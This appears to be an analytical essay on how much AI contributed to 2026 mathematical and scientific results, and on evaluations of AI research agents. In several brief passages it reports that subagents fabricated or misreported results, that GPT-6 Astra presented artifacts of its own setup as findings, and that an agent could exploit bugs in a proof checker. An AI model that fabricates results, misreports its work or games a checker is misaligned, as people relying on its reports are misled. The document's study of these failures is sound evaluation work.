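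The rumor was also a form of expert input, because it suggested to OpenAI's staff that such problems were within reach. It was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. They did solve Navier–Stokes in November, with a great deal of help from AI. Their result, which involves no outside force, is stronger than OpenAI's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except one and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any size. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of that size. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by at most about a million. The hypothesis itself is about where the zeta function equals zero,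 and those zeros control the error. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is a similar statement about primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually, and had learned the tools he thought it might need.

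*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says that he and Claude, at his direction, combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His main example concerns one of the older proofs of a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. In it, Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at each point to be counted. A function of a given complexity can have only so many zeros, so the more times it equals zero at each point, the fewer points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function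 into another, with each lift corresponding to one repetition. For primes up to a number *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes this part of the argument, which limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise, as the main difficulty. A more standard argument then shows that a zero in the wrong place would make the sums exceed that limit, and a known symmetry of the zeta function completes the proof.

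Alpöge says that he has little mastery of one of the main subjects the proof uses, and that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summary in the parts where Claude is the expert. He also credits OpenAI, whose models had produced a related argument in early October. That argument became the first entry in a timeline that ends with the finished proof on November 16. One of Alpöge's contributions was to recognize OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros and see how it could be used.

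The stages of expert input compare as follows:

| Stage | Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Human mathematics | Human mathematics |
| Choice of question | Clay Mathematics Institute posed it; staff chose it after the Euler result | Riemann posed it; Alpöge had long planned to attack it |
| Method | Agents, using an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed | Alpöge's simplified setting and analogy, then Claude's lifts and technical work |
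| Steering | Staff moved agents and passed findings between groups | Alpöge, though less toward the end |
| Selection | Staff, with Codex, chose which findings to share | Alpöge chose which ideas to pursue |
| Checking | GPT-6 Astra, using Lean | Claude and Alpöge, using Lean, then many outside mathematicians |
| Interpretation | OpenAI's written proof and explanation | Mathematicians, with AI help, still at work |

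### Results with less guidance

OpenAI announced the first of the year's well-known results in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model disproved this, which means some arrangements have far more such pairs than he expected. Kai Williams describes this as the first time a language model resolved even a somewhat famous problem, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

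In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". Kai Williams counts 706 of them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that counts 377 and says that most came from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves almost no room for steering, so these results come closer to unaided research than the Riemann proof does. But OpenAI decided what to release, and judging how reliably the model works alone would require knowing how many problems it failed to solve.

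Claude also worked with little guidance on an August result about two thirds of the zeta function's zeros. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a campaign of sixty launches, run by a coordinator. Claude wrote this account from the logs and no person edited it, which makes it an unusual historical source. Publishing the logs themselves would better support a claim of autonomy.

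A result of October 5 concerns how fast computers can solve two basic problems. The first, 3SUM, is to find whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as *n*² for the first and *n*³ for the second, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change saves only about 1 percent of the steps, even if the new method adds no other steps. The result's importance is theoretical, because arguments that relied on the old assumptions have lost their basis. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska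 Williams then simplified, strengthened and explained.

OpenAI released two results in optimization on November 24. Linear programming finds the best choice under many simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. One result is a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions. A popular method for linear programming moves along such edges, so some of its paths must be very long. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls these the two big open problems in the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The Hirsch disproof has passed a check in Lean.

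On December 4 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean. As with every other result here, people had posed the question long before the AI answered it.

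### New ideas or new combinations

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he still thought a proof was beyond current AI. Zador concludes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching further ahead than a person could. Zador is not a mathematician, and he generated the atlas's analysis automatically.

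Experts also see a great deal of existing mathematics in the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's (2026) guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, includes a census of the published theorems the proof uses.

That looks like Tao's second possibility, a new connection, and in Boden's terms it is mostly combination. The Deep Blue comparison doesn't fit Alpöge's account very well. Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second under fixed rules, whereas Alpöge describes an analogy with an older proof and a surprising guess about how long a chain to build. He also calls some of the ideas in the simplified setting new, but nobody can yet say how much of the finished proof depends on them.

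The Navier–Stokes proof seems closer to exploration, since it extends an approach that people had already introduced. Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending Buckmaster and Alpöge's version of that approach to the full problem. The year's disproofs also work within existing definitions. For example, mathematicians had already defined exotic spheres and looked for them. None of the results has so far introduced a concept that changes which questions mathematicians ask, as group theory did. But such a concept may take years to recognize, and it would be hard to find in a proof of 17 million lines of code.

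### Understanding and authorship

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a joint statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

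The written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's guide, written with AI models from three companies, reduces the main argument to thirteen statements but doesn't yet prove them in readable form. But within five days somebody had shortened the code to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

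A proof is useful even before anyone understands it. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional as soon as the proof was certain. The medalists' argument is therefore strongest for problems whose answers matter little in themselves, and which mathematicians chose because they expected to learn from the attempt. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". People do most of that work now, but Rubinstein's guide suggests that AI will also take part.

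Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, Konstantin Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

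Number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, writing as Persiflage (2026), disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He thinks the objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. In his view, Alpöge "discovered" the proof almost literally, like someone who finds the right book in an endless library. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

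The names on a paper are poor evidence of how the work was done. Companies that sell AI have reason to emphasize what their models did, and mathematicians have reason to emphasize what people did. Readers can learn much more from an account of each stage of the work, especially if it includes the prompts. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its Navier–Stokes prompts. Publishing them would let other mathematicians judge how much guidance the agents received.

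### What a cheap and exact check makes possible

Outside mathematicians certified the Riemann proof within a day, although none of them could have read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that these mathematicians confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run many of the same tests.

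A proof without a formal version takes much longer to check. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil publicized it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but Calegari warns that such models often report easily fixed errors as serious. Specialists will have to work through the draft to find out whether it can be repaired.

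An exact check also makes it worthwhile to run thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose an answer and only one is right. A proof checker will find that one. A test that wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers will pass about 100 of them along with the right one, so an answer that passes has only about a 1 percent chance of being right. Someone then has to examine every answer that passed, and adding agents gives that person more work. Most sciences have only this less reliable kind of test.

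Even in mathematics, checking the results depended on work people had done. Specialists wrote Mathlib, the shared library that contains the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and reviewed that definition carefully. Alpöge's release added statements of the generalized hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of these would be false if they used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", because they would then include zeros off the critical line. Specialists therefore have to review statements like these too.

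The checking programs can also have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a burst of bugs that people found in Lean's checkers in 2026 with the help of AI, and a worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked, but built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, which was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

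No program checks whether a theorem is worth proving. This hardly mattered for the famous problems of 2026, because generations of mathematicians had already judged them important. If an AI chose its own questions, specialists would have to judge the questions as well as the answers.

### Consequences for the three views

These results continue the rapid rise that Patel described, and they support the view that progress leads to unaided innovation more than any other. However, the need for human guidance hasn't fallen steadily. The single-prompt results came in October, and the heavily guided Riemann proof came in November. The amount of guidance probably depended more on the difficulty of the problem than on the date. None of the cases tests the premise that AI will learn what is worth studying, because people posed every question.

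Whether the results refute the view that AI can't originate ideas depends largely on what counts as rearranging human work. If rearranging means only repeating and lightly adapting what people have written, the results refute it. If it also includes connecting distant parts of a subject to settle a question that had been open for 167 years, the view may survive, but the limit it describes would exclude very little of what mathematicians do. Wolf's version is harder to refute because he said in advance that solving a problem somebody else had posed wouldn't count.

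The view that AI will innovate only alongside people fits the two most famous cases well. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, goes further and argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis on its own. OpenAI's September effort gives this some support, because it covered every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and its agents didn't prove the hypothesis. But OpenAI used a different model and moved the agents to Navier–Stokes within days, before the October result that helped Alpöge.

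A fairer test would repeat the work without Alpöge. Researchers could take a version of Claude that had never seen the proof, give it the problem and everything published up to early October 2026, and let it use as much computing power as he did. If it succeeded, his guidance had saved time but wasn't necessary. If it failed many times, they could add his ideas back one by one, starting with the simplified setting, to find out which ones it needed.

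## Whether AI can do original research that has no quick check

An agent working on a proof can quickly check whether each step holds, but one studying a new training method or a new drug gets much less quick feedback. Its results may be ambiguous, its experiment may be too small to show anything, or its question may turn out not to matter. It has to work out which of these problems it has, and decide what to do next, before anyone else sees the work.

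There is far less evidence about research that has no quick check than about mathematics. The most detailed evidence comes from one small experiment with two research questions.

### Questions that nobody has published an answer to

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper. The idea came from coauthors at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AI as Normal Technology. This design prevents the agent from looking up the answer and provides graders who have already spent months on the question.

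Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

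Kirgis and colleagues wrote the questions and gave some background, but did not hint at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for renting chips, access to the open web and the ability to start subagents. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The deadline was originally five days, but the researchers gave both agents an extra day. They also fixed a software fault and asked for more readable drafts, but gave no advice about either question.

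The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The personality paper's highest score was for originality, which counts against the view that AI can only rearrange human work. But that score is hard to reconcile with the written reviews, in which the graders found no novel contribution in either paper. They seem to have given credit for new components, such as datasets and some methods, without thinking that these produced a new result.

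The alarm paper shows the problem. Its agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also devised an alarm that used only the model's predictions and beat two existing methods on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

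The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both graders. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but neither agent did. The personality agent also made a small finding that interested the experts. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more generally. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

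### How the two projects failed

Both agents began with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own early ones. They then tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left.

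Small tests can lead an agent to drop ideas that work. Suppose all six ideas would work, but each test has only a 20 percent chance of showing it. The agent would wrongly drop about five of the six on average, and would drop all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A researcher who knew the tests were this weak would run larger ones before concluding anything.

The agents' reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that its agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." One reason may be that the AI reviews mixed fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in the most lenient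 reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can do good research, developers could use AI reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Having the same AI reviewers assess the human authors' papers would be a simple check.

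The agents also managed their resources badly. Neither used half of its model credits, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing how long work takes people.

The agents also failed to follow their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. On a project this long, the software has to condense the record of earlier work so the model can continue, and instructions can get lost in the process.

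Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions. The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or a tendency to cling to an early belief.

The failures did not include dishonesty, although seven of the eleven collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

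### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both were in experimental AI research. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the question themselves, so they may have been hard on an approach different from their own. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the reviews include specific reasons for rejection, and other experts can check most of them against the published material.

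The rules may have encouraged the negative results, because each agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing. But an agent that realized this could still have tried something else.

Another possible explanation is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and keeps it working. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, reports that some experts think a scaffold with tighter controls could solve some of the problems. The scaffold was also faulty. It had to restart one agent's session fourteen times and the other's five, and the agents lost some of their accumulated context each time.

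To test this explanation, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold. The first agent had underspent, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It found and used a dataset that had changed naturally, a clear improvement on the first attempt. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. The original scaffold is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the repeat covered only one question.

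A more serious limitation is that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have both been superseded, and better models might avoid some of these mistakes. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning wrote worse papers and only skimmed the literature, so the quality of the work depends on the model. Kirgis and colleagues planned a larger round with newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but don't appear to have published one yet.

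Other evidence about newer models is less systematic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to do original academic research, and describes the result as "actually interesting and useful". This is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how often the model fails or what specialists in the subject would think of the result.

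Follow-up tests also need questions whose answers the models don't already know. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a test based on four AI safety papers, checked for this by testing whether models could name the papers' authors. Three models, including Fable 5, named four of the five authors of one paper. They may not have read it, because many of the same people had written a well-known earlier paper. But a model that can guess a study's authors may also be able to guess its findings.

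### What peer review and automatic scores measure

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, has the best-known record of success in open-ended research. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026.

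The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so the bar was low. Even if each paper had only a 30 percent chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about 66 percent of the time. People also chose what to submit, and *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) quotes the developers as saying they "selected the most promising complete output". The result shows that the system could produce a paper good enough for a workshop, but not how reliably it could do this.

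Peer review is an unreliable measure even when nobody selects the submissions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers have limited time and may not be experts on the question. They judge whether a paper makes a convincing case, which is not quite the same as whether the research was sound.

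If an agent tries 20 methods that don't work, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look successful. If the agent reports only that one, a reviewer sees what looks like a single well-planned experiment, because the other 19 appear only in the logs. Fujimura cites research by Luo and colleagues, who found that such problems are much easier to detect from an AI system's logs and code than from its finished paper.

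Automatic scoring avoids disagreements between reviewers. A typical test asks an agent to train a small model faster or to raise its score on a benchmark, and a program measures the improvement. An agent can do very well on such a test without being able to choose a good question, because the person who designed the test has already decided what counts as progress. The agent also gets a clear signal after every attempt. The shadow evaluations did not provide that signal, so the agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or had just been tested poorly.

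An automatic score and a judgment by people can therefore differ even when both are accurate. Judgments can also change once the research is done. According to Fujimura, one large study found that people rated language models' research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. This is consistent with *IdeaTaste*, where AI proposals fell furthest behind in expected success.

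### Agents that choose their own questions

People chose the questions in the shadow evaluations, and The AI Scientist worked within a field its user specified. In October 2026, Fujimura instead let agents choose the questions, then reported every run that counted toward the evaluation.

The instructions asked for research on societal problems that could use open data, but named no topic. The research agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, had to list recent technologies, look for decisions outside computer science that those technologies could improve, and write at least twelve candidate questions. It then discarded candidates that had obvious answers, lacked public data or repeated earlier work. A second model criticized the best five. The agent chose one question, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper. A third model reran the analysis and reviewed the paper, which the agent then revised.

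All five runs produced a finished paper, and each first draft took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours. Nobody gave the agents advice about the research during the runs. The agents considered 77 questions in total. The ones they chose included how to find small wetlands in satellite data and how to estimate changes in the variety of crops on Swiss farms.

One agent investigated whether satellite data could improve the matching of wetlands with similar water conditions. Its draft reported an improvement, even though its own planned check had found an equally large one with scrambled data. The reviewing model noticed this, and the agent revised its conclusion to say that it had not established any benefit. This agent used criticism better than the agents in the shadow evaluations, perhaps because it only had to interpret existing results more honestly, while the shadow evaluations required a better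 experiment or a new idea.

Whether the papers are original contributions is doubtful. Two further AI models assessed them, with these average scores:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |

In 19 of 20 reviews, these models also rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura plans a human assessment but has not reported one, so nobody yet knows whether specialists in wetlands or crops would want the results. The AI scores may also be too generous, because in the shadow evaluations the AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

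People still strongly influenced the choice of question. During development, Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 runs. When the instructions gave no field or selection procedure, the agent picked a classical probability problem and used only about 12 minutes of its three hours. One agent told to work in computer science devoted 7 of its 15 candidate questions to storage, caching and similar topics, apparently inspired by the limits on its own computer. After Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so that sentence may not explain the whole shift.

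The selection procedure counts as expert input under the definition used here, because a researcher wrote it and improved it after seeing what earlier agents did. But it was general advice, more like a course in research methods than help with a particular project. An agent that developed such a procedure itself would be closer to doing unaided research.

The agents also made very similar choices. Four of the five used the same collection of satellite data, although they could not see one another's work. This was partly because the procedure required a recent technology and public data. Still, it is a small example of Narayanan's worry that researchers who rely on the same models will explore fewer directions.

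### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested more recent models on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning a research project, analyzing data and designing a chart. Its graders use a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. In the October round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean 65 percent of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The work on every task would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

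GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that closely resembles those in the shadow evaluations. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Raising the limit was well within its technical skill, but it failed to consider whether its own setup had caused the surprising result.

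*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task in the November round, again. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it harder for them to improve through self-review.

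This is the best available evidence that newer models also fail in the ways seen in the shadow evaluations. It also suggests that models are improving. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about a month. The average may understate progress, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But the last few requirements may depend most on judgment, so the remaining gap could be harder to close than it looks.

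### Results that depend on nature

An agent doing AI research can at least run its own experiments, but in biology it may need someone to grow cells or make molecules, and the living system determines the result.

OpenAI's protein designs are an example of research with a clear test. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so researchers often start by looking for a molecule that binds to it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models can design new proteins that bind to such targets by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models helped supply the amino acid sequences and select candidates. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested, or about 11 percent, attached to their targets.

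An 11 percent success rate can be very useful in a laboratory. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding, 26 tests give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At a 1 percent success rate, the same chance would take 299 tests. A better designer therefore saves much laboratory work even if most of its designs fail. The real number of tests would vary, because some of the five targets may be much easier than others.

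Binding is only an early step. A protein that attaches to its target may attach too weakly, also attach to other molecules, or have no useful effect. Laboratory tests can confirm that these designs are new molecules that bind, but further experiments are needed to learn whether they are useful. The task also provides the target, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which target is worth pursuing.

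In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of gene editing, in a more open search of DNA databases that lasted 21 hours. In early October, CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the system's function was still unknown.

CRISPR's history shows how much work can remain at that stage. Researchers in Japan noticed its unusual repeated DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that it protects bacteria against viruses until 2007. The agents' finding might also prove important, or it might have no use. Further database searches could suggest what the system does, but only an experiment can confirm it.

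Scientists also dispute who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

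The two groups could also have reached the same result independently. They may have been searching much the same public data, and Fujimura's agents repeatedly arrived at similar topics without any contact. The prompts and logs would show how much people steered the agents. Checking whether Claude had learned something relevant in training would require a record of the training data.

If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding is also less clearly new, because someone in the field already knew it but had not published it. That wouldn't necessarily count against the agents' ability, since a person who independently finds something a rival has not yet published has still made a discovery.

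### Slow, costly and noisy experiments

In mathematics, thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the failures with little time or money lost. This strategy works less well when research requires experiments, partly because each one takes time. An agent whose experiments take an hour can complete 144 rounds in six days, learning from each before starting the next. If each experiment takes two weeks, it can complete 26 rounds in a year. Running 10,000 agents allows more experiments per round, if somebody can pay for them, but doesn't shorten the rounds.

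Noise adds to the cost. Suppose a researcher compares treated and untreated cells, and *d* is the true difference between the groups divided by the usual variation between cells (the standard deviation). A common rule of thumb for the number of measurements needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent threshold for false alarms.

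| True difference relative to the variation | Measurements needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 64 |
| 1/4 | 256 |
| 1/10 | 1,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many measurements. A researcher who used 10 measurements per group to look for an effect half as large as the variation would miss it about four times in five. An agent that dropped ideas after one small test, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, would often throw away good ones. An agent doing computing research could run a larger test the same afternoon, but the same mistake in a clinical trial could set the work back by years.

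Good judgment matters more when experiments are expensive. AI agents' successes in mathematics don't show that they have enough of it, because they could make so many failed attempts there. Protein design falls between mathematics and fields where experiments are expensive, since a laboratory can test hundreds of molecules but not billions. Better simulations could let agents test many more ideas in some sciences, though someone would still have to establish where a simulation can be trusted.

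### Whether the obstacle is judgment or access

An agent may fail to make a discovery because it chose badly or because it lacked something it needed. Better access to laboratories, data and computing power would fix only the second problem.

The shadow evaluations suggest that the agents were limited mainly by their judgment. They had money and time left, and the extra day didn't save either paper. The personality agent spent nine hours of that day testing a new method on three powerful chips, then recorded that the test had failed and stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of credits, but only because it had used most of them before settling on an idea. Epoch's examples also suggest a lack of judgment, since raising a token limit takes no special permission.

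Other failures come from limited access to models. One of Fujimura's agents wanted to test whether software that separates sounds would preserve faint bird calls. It ranked this second among its 17 questions, but dropped it because it could not get the model it needed. In another case, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at its full ability because the company had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in advanced AI research. A poor result from such a model would be weak evidence about what AI can do without the restriction.

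Researchers could separate the effects of budget and expert advice by changing one at a time. They could run the same project with a much larger budget but no advice, and again with the original budget and one sentence from an expert, such as "test this on real data before you give up." If the advice helps more than the larger budget, the agent lacked judgment. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the need for advice is shrinking.

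The enzyme system would make a good test in biology. Claude could propose what the enzymes do and design experiments to find out. The work from that point on could still count as unaided if technicians only followed Claude's written instructions. If the results were unclear, the biologists watching would have to not suggest what to try next.

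## How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies are well placed to find out whether AI can do research, because their researchers use it every day and can test the results on the next model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures about themselves, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how fast the models improve, so they give little evidence of who had the ideas.

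### What OpenAI gives its agents to do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. The intern doesn't need to be original, since somebody else defines the task. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

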